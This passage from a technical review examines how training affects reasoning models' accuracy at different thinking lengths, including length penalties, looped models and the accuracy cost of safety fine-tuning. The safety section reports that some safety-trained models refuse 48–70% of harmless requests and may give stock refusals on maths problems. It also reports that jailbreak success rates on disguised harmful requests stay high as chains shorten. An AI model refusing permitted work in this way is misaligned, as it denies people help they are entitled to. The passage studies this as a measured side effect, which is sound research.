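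| Test set | Training (points) | Length (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the earlier model's answers, which is nearly five doublings. Each doubling therefore added about 5.7 points on average, and the whole effect of training was roughly equal to the gain from one doubling.

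Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had estimated that training and longer output each accounted for about half of the gain. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking. But the model still wrote about twice as much as the earlier model, so they attributed some of the effect of length to training. Ord's method corrects for this.

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from a better model than the 2024 release, the method would count that advantage as an effect of training, so the true effect of training would be even smaller. The method also assumes a straight line, which can't hold for scores near 0% or 100%. Ord notes that this exaggerates the split on the AIME problems, though a curve that levels off still attributes more of the gain to length. Anthropic hasn't said that it used GRPO, so the result is evidence about reinforcement learning for reasoning in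 general.

The order of the two steps matters even more. Ord changes the model first and then adds tokens. One could instead add tokens to the earlier model and then change the model. If the earlier model gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, one would then attribute all 34 points on MATH to training and none to length. The earlier model's curve at those lengths is unknown, but forcing s1's starting model to continue added only about 2 points on AIME, which suggests the curve would be fairly flat. Ord says that training teaches the model to use long chains productively. His 28 points thus come from extra inference compute, but the model probably couldn't have gained them without the training.

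### Skipping the long chain

If most of the gain comes from the long chain, removing the chain should remove most of the gain. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They prefilled the model's thinking section with one sentence saying the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to a written solution. They call this NoThinking, although the model still works out the solution step by step. The model learned long chains by SFT on R1's outputs, so the test is only indirect evidence about GRPO.

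On two sets of formal theorems, NoThinking did as well as ordinary thinking with less than a third of the tokens. On mathematics and programming problems, it scored lower with a single answer but matched ordinary thinking at the largest number of samples (16 or 64), using 2 to 5 times fewer tokens per answer. It also did much better on AIME and on programming than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same design. The model could therefore use some of what it had learned from R1 without writing out a long chain of reasoning.

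Ma and colleagues then gave both modes the same token limit. At 700 tokens on AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking 28.9%. A limit this low favours NoThinking because it cuts thinking off partway through its chain. At about 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead with one answer, and NoThinking was ahead with two or more.

| At 3,500 tokens per answer (%) | Pass@k | Majority vote |
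|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, thinking | 73.3 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2024, NoThinking | 77.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, thinking | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025, NoThinking | 53.7 | 33.3 |

Without a limit this low, the long chain does far better on AIME. Earlier tests of the same model by Wu and by Shen and colleagues gave 77.8% and 73.3% on AIME 2024 with one full-length answer, roughly 30 points above the NoThinking vote. Shen and colleagues measured an average of about 11,000 tokens per answer, fewer than four 3,500-token answers would use. Differences in test settings are unlikely to explain so large a gap. NoThinking does best where a program can check the result. On the theorem sets, several short attempts matched one long chain with a quarter of the total tokens.

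### Penalties on length

Developers can penalise length in the reward. Suppose the reward is $\text{Acc}(L) - \lambda L$, where $\text{Acc}(L)$ is the model's accuracy at a length of $L$ tokens and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows that the best length is then where one more token adds exactly $\lambda$ to accuracy. Before training, the invented model from the first section has accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 65 and 65% at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. A penalty of 2 points per thousand tokens reduces these to rewards of 38, 46, 52, 49 and 33, so the best length is 4,000 tokens, where accuracy is 60%. A penalty of 0.5 points moves the best length to 8,000. In this idealised account, the penalty changes how long the model reasons but not its accuracy at any given length.

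In real training, the curve keeps changing. Early on, a model may not yet be able to use long chains, and a fixed length penalty removes them before it can learn to use them. *Not All Tokens Matter* therefore starts with a small bonus for length and later turns it into a penalty. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows the problem in a toy task where a small model multiplies a list of numbers. After 50,000 steps of pretraining, reinforcement learning with a length penalty made the model both accurate and brief. After only 5,000 steps of pretraining, the same penalty made training fail, although without it the model learned the task by writing long answers.

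A length penalty can also be too strong. If it nearly cancels the reward for a long correct answer, training treats that answer much like a wrong one. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

Well-tuned length penalties do better. *LACONIC* (2026) trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, separately for average lengths of 1,000, 1,500, 1,750 and 2,000 tokens, using a penalty that adjusts itself to keep the average near the target. These models matched or beat those from other length-control methods while using fewer tokens. *DLER* (2025) compared four penalties within one training recipe. The simplest, which gives no reward to any answer over the target length, did as well as the more complex ones. Changing the penalty changed the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve the trade-off,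 though the full recipe gave a better trade-off than the earlier methods.

In both cases the curve seems to have shifted left, with about the same accuracy for fewer tokens. But there is only one data point for each trained model, so, as with the DPO experiments on length, the results can't show whether any model lost the gains at the top end of its curve.

*Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the average slope of accuracy against inference compute, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, which is a suitable measure for testing this. It counts unfinished answers separately. The slope has to be reported with the accuracy at the largest budget, because it also flattens when a model reaches the same maximum accuracy sooner.

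Training for a range of lengths may avoid the choice of a single point. *BudgetThinker* (2025) gives the model a stated budget $B$ and adds a reward for an answer of length $|y|$ that comes close to it:

$$\max\left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{B-|y|}{B}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ is larger when the answer is over the budget than when it is under. With $B=2{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$, an answer of 1,500 tokens scores 0.94. Training moves through the budgets in stages and ends with a phase that mixes them all, so that the model doesn't forget how to work at the earlier ones.

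## Experiments on safety training of models that already reason

Most of the training described so far aimed at correct answers, whereas safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. When developers apply it to a model that already reasons, any change in accuracy on mathematics or science is a side effect, so these experiments are the most direct test of how alignment affects reasoning.

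### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this side effect on s1.1-32B, the successor to s1 that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They fine-tuned it for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs every harmful request with a fixed, short piece of thinking and an immediate refusal. The other dataset was a sample of harmful requests from the one introduced in *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which a reasoning model thinks at length before it responds. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 test requests that drew a harmful answer, according to an automatic classifier.

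| | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but reduced average accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the safety tax. AIME makes up a third of the average although it has only 30 problems, but after SafeChain the model also solved 14 fewer GPQA questions and 21 fewer MATH500 problems.

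The format of the model's answers may explain some of the larger loss. The model that s1.1 started from scored 65.2% on MATH500 in these tests, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured 84.0%. A test that lowers the score of a model with an ordinary writing style by 19 points could lower the score just as much for a model whose style DirectRefusal has changed.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more models with 32 billion parameters. One was DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The other was LIMO, which, like s1.1, learned to reason by SFT. The harmful score is in brackets:

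| GPQA accuracy (%) | s1.1 | R1-Distill-Qwen | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 58.6 (60.4) | 55.6 (50.7) | 49.5 (29.5) |
| After SafeChain | 51.5 (30.8) | 54.5 (42.1) | 41.4 (30.5) |
| After DirectRefusal | 35.4 (0.8) | 40.4 (6.3) | 34.8 (1.2) |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of all three models by about 15 points or more. SafeChain lowered the R1 distillation's accuracy by only one point, or two questions, but also made it only slightly safer. A larger distillation of R1 wrote the SafeChain responses, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. SafeChain worked worst on LIMO, whose accuracy fell by 8 points while its harmful score rose by one.

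### SafeChain's contrary result

Jiang and colleagues reported that their dataset made models safer and preserved their reasoning. They took 50,000 requests, split evenly across four categories, and had R1-Distill-Llama-70B write five responses to each. They kept the 40,000 requests for which the safety classifier Llama Guard rated all five responses safe, and used one response to each as a training example. For comparison, they built a second dataset that paired the same requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. They fine-tuned two small R1 distillations on each dataset. The last column gives the share of safe responses to StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

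| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval (code) | LiveCodeBench (code) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| After GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| After SafeChain | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| After GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 |
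| After SafeChain | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |

Training on the GPT-3.5 answers more than halved accuracy on LiveCodeBench, while training on SafeChain left it unchanged. Other results are harder to believe. After SafeChain, the 8-billion-parameter model solved eight more AIME problems, though it is unlikely to have learned competition mathematics from safety data. Jiang and colleagues always took the most probable token, which can leave reasoning models stuck repeating themselves, and they penalized repetition only in the coding tests. They measured 40.0% on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model, well below the 56.7% and 60.0% that Yang, Shen and their colleagues measured. If the original models often got stuck, almost any fine-tuning might have raised their scores by reducing repetition, and that gain could hide a real loss of reasoning ability. The HumanEval scores fit this explanation,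 since they rose after training on either dataset, even the GPT-3.5 answers that lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both models that Jiang and colleagues trained are closely related to the model that generated the data, and in the tests by Huang and colleagues, the closely related model was the one that lost only one point. The training sets also differed, because Huang and colleagues used only plainly harmful requests rather than the full mix of four categories. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found that SFT on SafeChain and two similar datasets can reduce reasoning accuracy, depending on the data's quality and consistency.

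### Accuracy at one budget

Huang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues ran each model at a single default budget. Their results show that performance can fall at that budget, but not what happens to the slope or ceiling of the curve. If DirectRefusal taught s1.1 to think briefly about everything, including mathematics, then making it think for longer, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with s1, might recover much of the loss. If its reasoning chains stayed as long as before but contained more mistakes, extra tokens would help less. Comparing the length of the chains before and after training would help distinguish these two cases.

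A search found no study that reports a model's chain lengths on reasoning problems, or its accuracy at several token budgets, both before and after safety training. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*. They used reinforcement learning on SafeChain requests to further train L1, a small model that can follow an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. The reward combined a Llama Guard safety score with a penalty for missing the requested length. Before this training, L1's accuracy on GPQA rose steadily from 512 to 3,600 tokens, and on AIME it levelled off after about 2,048. But Balaji and colleagues compare the two versions only on safety. They also give AIME results at several lengths, though the caption attributes these to the safety-trained model and the text mostly to the original, so they can't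 show how accuracy varies with length after safety training.

Other studies have varied the thinking budget and measured only safety. Jiang and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B responded safely to 36% of StrongReject requests by default, 99.7% with an empty chain of thought, and 42% when forced to keep thinking. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) cut the chains of three R1 models from 1,024 tokens to none. Attacks using StrongReject requests succeeded less often as the chains got shorter, but on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the success rate stayed high until the chains had almost disappeared. A developer can therefore make these models much safer without training by turning off their thinking, but loses the accuracy that thinking adds.

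### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the suspicion about unfamiliar data by having s1.1-7B rewrite the safety reasoning and refusals in its training set in its own words. They kept the original text if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. They then fine-tuned the model on either the original or the rewritten version of three datasets. STAR-1 contains longer reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT contains a three-step check for harm. Accuracy is the average over GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Safety is the average share of safe responses on three test sets.

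| s1.1-7B (%) | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost with the original version, but lowered safety by 3 points. Rewriting STAR-1 made little difference. On s1.1-32B, tested with AIME instead of MMLU-Pro, the original DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%.

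In another test, Xie and colleagues kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and increased the share that were rewritten from 0% to 100%. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. A separate run with 600 original examples reached only 16.4%, so results can differ by about a dozen points between runs that should be alike, but the 37-point gain is much larger.

The best result came from training small adapters on top of the frozen network. With rewritten data, safety reached 98.7% and average accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training. If this holds, a model can learn to refuse without reasoning less accurately. But in the matching run with original data, five of the eight test scores, including all three in the safety average, equal the model's scores before training to the decimal, as though the training had barely taken effect. The adapter result needs repeating before anyone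 relies on it.

All of these tests capped thinking and answer together at 5,000 tokens, which is low for reasoning models. The 32-billion-parameter s1.1 scored 26.7% on AIME under this cap, but 40.0% in the tests by Huang and colleagues. If safety training shortens a model's reasoning, the cap hurts the original model more than the trained one, so the safety tax under a higher cap could be larger than these figures suggest.

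A model may need very little safety data. Training on ten examples raised average safety from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. The same models refused between 48% and 70% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, none of which the original model refused. Xie and colleagues don't report how well these models reasoned after training. With larger samples of DirectRefusal, accuracy fell from 56.6% after 100 examples to 16.4% after 600, so most of the safety gain may come well before most of the loss in accuracy.

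### GRPO with safety rewards

GRPO also avoids unfamiliar text, because the model learns from its own answers. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to R1 distillations of three sizes after brief SFT on 100 safety examples. GPT-4o graded each response to a harmful request on whether the chain of thought assessed the request's safety, the response was free of harmful content, the reasoning and the answer agreed, and the refusal offered useful advice. The training also included mathematics, coding and general questions with their own rewards.

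At each step the safety and reasoning data may pull the weights in conflicting directions. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ that of the reasoning loss. Sun and colleagues replace $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min\left(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle\right)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The formula changes the safety gradient $g_s$ only when the inner product $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$ is negative, in which case it removes the part that works against reasoning. For example, in a model with two weights, if $g_s=(3,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,2)$, the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. This is the closest gradient to $g_s$ that doesn't conflict with $g_r$. The method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety data, so that the correction removes less of the safety signal.

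Sun and colleagues prove that the total loss in reasoning reward is then at most a constant times the sum of the squared step lengths. The guarantee holds for small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples. It also covers only the kind of problem in the training data and responses of the length the model writes during training. The table shows average accuracy on AIME, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU (a broad knowledge test), with the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak in brackets.

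| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 45.9 (56.0) | 65.5 (53.2) | 73.3 (56.0) |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 43.5 (85.6) | 61.5 (89.6) | 68.7 (92.8) |
| GRPO, one safety reward | 44.2 (93.2) | 61.7 (99.2) | 72.5 (95.2) |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 (98.0) | 64.8 (98.4) | 73.8 (100.0) |

SAVeR² kept average accuracy within 1.5 points of the starting model at all three sizes, and of the two larger changes, one was a gain and the other a loss. The 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems, a loss that the average doesn't show. Plain GRPO, with a single reward for a safe response, already did fairly well, losing 0.9 to 3.7 points.

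The gradient correction's contribution is less clear. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500 and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 93.1% and 33.7% for the full method. Leaving out the reasoning data gave 90.6% and 30.1%. But plain GRPO reached 34.9% on LiveCodeBench, higher than the full method, so differences of a point or two there mean little. The reasoning data may also have taught the model something new, which would offset a loss without preventing it.

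The main results come with many unnecessary refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety scores match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless requests, up from 5% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22% and lowered the average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%, but Sun and colleagues give no reasoning scores for that version. They also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so it is a poor measure of long reasoning.

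Responses grew slightly longer during training, which Sun and colleagues attribute to more elaborate safety reasoning. Because the training mixed harmful requests with mathematics and code, the average length doesn't show whether the model thought more or less on reasoning problems.

### Refusing, short examples or unfamiliar text

Learning to refuse can't account for most of the accuracy loss, because the loss doesn't consistently track gains in safety. Accuracy did fall as safety rose with s1.1-32B, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable. But SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy without making it any safer. Rewriting DirectRefusal kept nearly all of the safety with about a quarter of the accuracy loss, and SAVeR² made models much safer with almost no average loss in accuracy.

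Refusals could still lower accuracy if they spread to ordinary problems. Xie and colleagues compared answers to MATH500 before and after safety training and found little overlap in wording, which they attributed to stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". If s1.1-7B was refusing to do mathematics, part of its drop from 81.4% to 10.2% on MATH500 would not reflect weaker reasoning. Counting the refusals would show how much of the drop they explain.

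Short examples are a more plausible cause. DirectRefusal did far more damage than SafeChain with the same number of examples and epochs, and training on GPT-3.5's direct answers did more damage than training on SafeChain's long answers to the same requests. The DPO experiments showed that a preference for short answers can quickly halve a model's score on AIME. But long examples didn't protect LIMO, so length can't be the only factor. Safety training also has little need for long examples. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short or template reasoning made models about as safe as longer reasoning did, while examples with no reasoning either failed to improve safety or made reasoning worse.

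Unfamiliar training text explains the widest range of results. It fits the one-point loss when a related model wrote the data, the benefit of rewriting the data, and the small losses under GRPO. But the evidence is weaker than Xie and colleagues suggest. They measured how much each trained model's answers on MATH500 differed from the original model's, and found that accuracy fell as this difference grew. A model that starts getting problems wrong, or refusing them, will give different answers whatever the cause, so this correlation is almost guaranteed. Their rewriting experiment is better evidence because it changes the data, but it also replaces one fixed passage of thinking, repeated in every example, with hundreds of varied and possibly longer ones.

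The loss in reasoning also depends on the starting model. SFT on STAR-1 lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 4 points and s1.1-7B's by 17, though on different tests. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and training on another 1,000 about safety may easily overwrite that ability. More thorough training in reasoning offers limited protection, since DirectRefusal still lowered the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation's GPQA score by 15 points.

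An experimenter could separate the effect of the training data's length from that of its unfamiliarity by having the model and an unrelated one each rewrite every refusal at two lengths, say with 50 and 500 tokens of thinking. Training a copy of the original model on each of the four sets of refusals, then testing the copies at several thinking budgets, would also show whether longer thinking can recover the performance lost in safety training.

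## Experiments on models that repeat their layers

The experiments so far used extra test-time compute to generate more text, either longer chains of thought or more answers. A looped model can also use extra compute to run the same layers several times before it writes each token. It has to learn during training how to use these passes, so later training could weaken their benefit.

### How extra passes work

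A typical looped model has a few opening layers, a shared block and a few closing layers. The opening layers turn the text into an internal representation $e$. The shared block then updates a state $s$ a total of $r$ times, and the closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token:

$$s_i=F(s_{i-1},e)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p_r=\text{softmax}\big(W\,C(s_r)\big)$$

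Here $F$ is the shared block, $C$ is the closing layers, and $W$ gives each possible token a score, which the softmax function converts into a probability. Every pass uses the same weights, so a user can raise $r$ without making the model larger. Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, has this design. Ouro, a 2025 family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, repeats its whole stack of layers and feeds the output of each pass straight into the next. It also has an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each pass whether to stop.

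Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, trained their own model on Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter design, and an ordinary model of the same size on the same data:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary model | Looped, 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.1 | 60.7 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 44.2 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 63.8 |

The looped model needs two passes to beat the ordinary one, and the gains shrink quickly after that. An ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters, which uses about as much compute per token as three passes of the looped model, scored 82.8% and 64.5%. In this comparison, looping reduced the number of parameters needed but did not save compute.

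Extra passes mostly refine a choice among tokens that were already likely. In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) converted OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary open model, into a looped one by repeating its four middle layers. The most probable token stayed the same across four passes at 95.6% of positions. Where it changed, the new token had almost always been among the top five after one pass. These changes can still matter a great deal, because at a rate of 4.4% a 200-token solution would contain about nine of them, and even one can alter the rest of the solution.

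The compute used for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of passes, so 4,000 tokens at four passes use about as much compute as 16,000 tokens at one pass. Training could reduce the benefit of extra passes without affecting the benefit of extra tokens, or the reverse. To tell which benefit changed, an evaluator has to vary the number of passes while holding the number of tokens fixed, or vice versa.

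### SFT and the number of passes

Ouro's developers settled on four passes for most of its training. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, ran Ouro-1.4B at up to twice that depth, before and after SFT on 400,000 mathematics examples. They also tested their own training method, STARS:

| Average accuracy on five mathematics sets (%) | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
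|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| After ordinary SFT | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| After STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

Going from two passes to four added 2.9 points before ordinary SFT and 5.2 after it, so the benefit of depth survived within the range the model had trained on. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply both before and after SFT. AMC 2023, where each problem is worth 2.5 points, accounts for the lower score at eight passes after SFT, which makes the fall look worse. On the other four sets, the average at eight passes rose from 58.9% before SFT to 60.6% after.

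Yang and colleagues explain the collapse in terms of whether repeated passes converge to a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. Whether a small disturbance near that point dies out depends on the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the state before a pass alters the state after it. Specifically, it depends on the spectral radius of $J$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Over eight passes, a disturbance shrinks to about 0.4% of its size if the spectral radius is 0.5 and grows more than fourfold if it is 1.2.

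Computing the eigenvalues of so large a matrix is impractical. STARS instead multiplies a random vector by $J$ and rescales the result to get a direction $v$ in which disturbances tend to grow. It then penalises how much $J$ stretches $v$:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\lVert Jv\rVert^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and each training step uses a random number of passes between 1 and 16. In a small model trained to add four-digit numbers, training this way kept accuracy at 100% however many passes the model ran. On Ouro, it only halved the drop in accuracy between four and eight passes, even though about a sixth of training steps used eight passes or more.

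Once the state has settled at a stable fixed point, more passes do no harm, but they can't improve the answer either. Even if STARS worked perfectly, the curve would only level off where it now falls.

SFT can also teach a model to do in one pass some of what used to take several. Chen and colleagues had their looped model answer 50,000 questions with four passes, then fine-tuned the shared block to reproduce those answers with one pass. They used no reference answers and kept wrong answers in the training set. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 43.0% with one pass and from 49.3% to 52.3% with four. The gain from extra passes shrank slightly, from 10.7 points to 9.4, but barely changed as a share of the problems missed with one pass (17% before fine-tuning and 16% after).

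The number of passes used in training mattered too. On GSM8K, the original model scored 56.2% with four passes. Fine-tuning on the same answers with four passes raised this only to 56.9%, while fine-tuning with one pass raised it to 62.7%. The advantage of training with one pass disappeared in a version of the model that did not feed $e$ back into every pass, so it may not carry over to designs like Ouro's.

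### Accuracy per doubling of compute

*Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) held the number of passes fixed and varied the number of tokens. The researchers rebuilt Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which doesn't repeat its layers, on the designs of Ouro and Huginn during SFT, and gave an unmodified copy the same SFT. They then cut off each model's answers at limits from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the FLOPs per answer. The slope gives the percentage points of accuracy gained from each doubling of compute.

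| AIME 2024 to 2026 | Points per doubling | Compute per token, relative to ordinary | Accuracy with a 32,000-token limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.79 | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| Ouro design, 2 passes | 2.12 | 1.91 | 11.8 |
| Huginn design, 3 passes | 2.26 | 1.90 | 13.3 |
| TaH2, up to 2 passes | 2.74 | 1.21 | 15.5 |

The Huginn design repeats only half the layers, so three passes use about as much compute as two passes through all the layers. Adding an exit gate to the Ouro design raised its slope to 2.27. The Ouro and Huginn designs all had steeper slopes than the ordinary model, but the ordinary model was more accurate over the range of compute where the curves overlap.

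A looped model with a steeper slope can still score below an ordinary model if its curve starts too low. At the same number of tokens, two passes use nearly twice the compute of one, and the ordinary model would gain about 1.7 points from that much extra compute. The second pass must therefore add at least 1.7 points at the same token limit for the looped model to match the ordinary one at equal compute. If it adds only 0.7, the looped model is one point behind. With slopes of 2.12 points per doubling of compute for the looped model and 1.79 for the ordinary one, it needs about three doublings, or eight times the compute, to catch up, and either curve may flatten before then.

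The slopes also depend heavily on how many answers were left unfinished. Judging by its compute at the 32,000-token limit, the ordinary model averaged about 27,000 tokens per answer, so a limit of 16,000 or less cut off many answers, and a higher limit may help mainly by letting more of them finish. All the models had already been through SFT, so the comparison shows how the designs differ after SFT but not whether SFT made any model's slope steeper.

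TaH2 is an adaptive method that You and colleagues developed because extra passes helped so few tokens. In the Ouro design, going from one pass to two left the prediction loss almost unchanged for 52% of tokens and made it worse for 22%. TaH2 trains a small network, the decider, to predict which tokens will benefit. The training signal comes from the change in loss:

$$\delta=\log p_{2}(y)-\log p_{1}(y)$$

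where $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the probabilities of the correct next token after one and two passes. If an extra pass raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.6, $\delta$ is about 0.41 and the token is worth another pass. If it raises the probability from 0.950 to 0.951, $\delta$ is about 0.001 and the pass is probably wasted. The decider learns to continue on the tokens with the largest gains, which together account for 99% of the total gain.

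TaH2 averaged 1.23 passes per token on AIME. It reached 15.4% at the amount of compute where the ordinary model levelled off at 12.0%. A version that connected passes in the same way but made two passes on every token scored 14.6% on the same problems, so most of the improvement didn't come from the decider. The decider mainly cut the compute per token, from about twice the ordinary model's to 1.21 times. A majority vote over 32 answers raised TaH2's score by 11.8 points to 27.3%, a slightly larger gain than the ordinary model's 9.9 points.

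TaH2 also gained nothing from being allowed more passes than it was trained for. A version trained for up to eight passes scored 16.2% on AIME, and it scored the same when allowed up to twelve. Restricting that version to four passes after training lowered its accuracy to 13.4%, below the 15.8% reached by a version trained for four.

### GRPO and the last pass

In a looped model, GRPO raises or lowers the token probabilities from the last pass. Earlier passes still change because they share the same weights, but GRPO does not directly reward what they would have predicted on their own. RLTT, a variant of GRPO, tries to correct this by applying each answer's advantage to the log-probabilities from every pass.

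Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Self-Improvement*, compared both methods on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version of Ouro that reasons at length. They also tested their own method, D-LoopOPD, which uses no rewards. It trains the model's predictions after two passes to match its predictions after four, on text that the model generates with two passes. Each score below is an average over 16 answers per problem, with a limit of about 31,000 tokens:

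| AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 39.2 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 0.4 | 41.9 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| RLTT | 0.0 | 26.9 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| D-LoopOPD | 1.9 | 47.5 | 66.9 | 71.7 |

GRPO left the curve almost unchanged. Going from two passes to four added 22.9 points before training and 21.0 after, a difference that could easily be chance with only 30 problems. GRPO improved accuracy most at two passes, so rewarding only the last pass evidently doesn't confine the improvement to that pass. But this is a mild test because GRPO had little effect overall, raising average four-pass accuracy across three years of AIME from 55.5% to 56.6%. A run that changed the model more might also change how much the model gains from extra passes.

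Small gains from reinforcement learning seem common with these models. Marchenko and colleagues report that Ouro's developers saw no gain from it on the final Ouro model. To investigate when it helps, Marchenko and colleagues ran RLTT six times on their own 1.4-billion-parameter design, always with four passes. The one clear success started from a checkpoint that solved about 30% of its GSM8K attempts, and it raised accuracy on the test from 35.3% to 47.3%. Another run started from a later checkpoint that already solved about 77% of its MATH attempts and produced no gain. The remaining four used a learning rate ten times lower and barely changed the model.

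They attribute the difference between the first two runs to groups in which every answer is right, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. The solve rate alone doesn't establish this. If every problem had a 77% chance of success, all eight answers would be right in only 12% of groups. The explanation works if the model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. The runs also differed in starting checkpoint and task, so the solve rate may not explain the difference.

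Reinforcement learning can also stop a looped model from using its later passes. In a larger model, Marchenko and colleagues weighted each pass's contribution to the loss by the exit gate's probability of stopping there, and let training adjust those probabilities. The probability of stopping at the last pass fell from 0.29 to 0.03 within about 100 steps. Responses grew from about 500 tokens to 6,500, three-quarters of them hit the length limit, and the reward collapsed.

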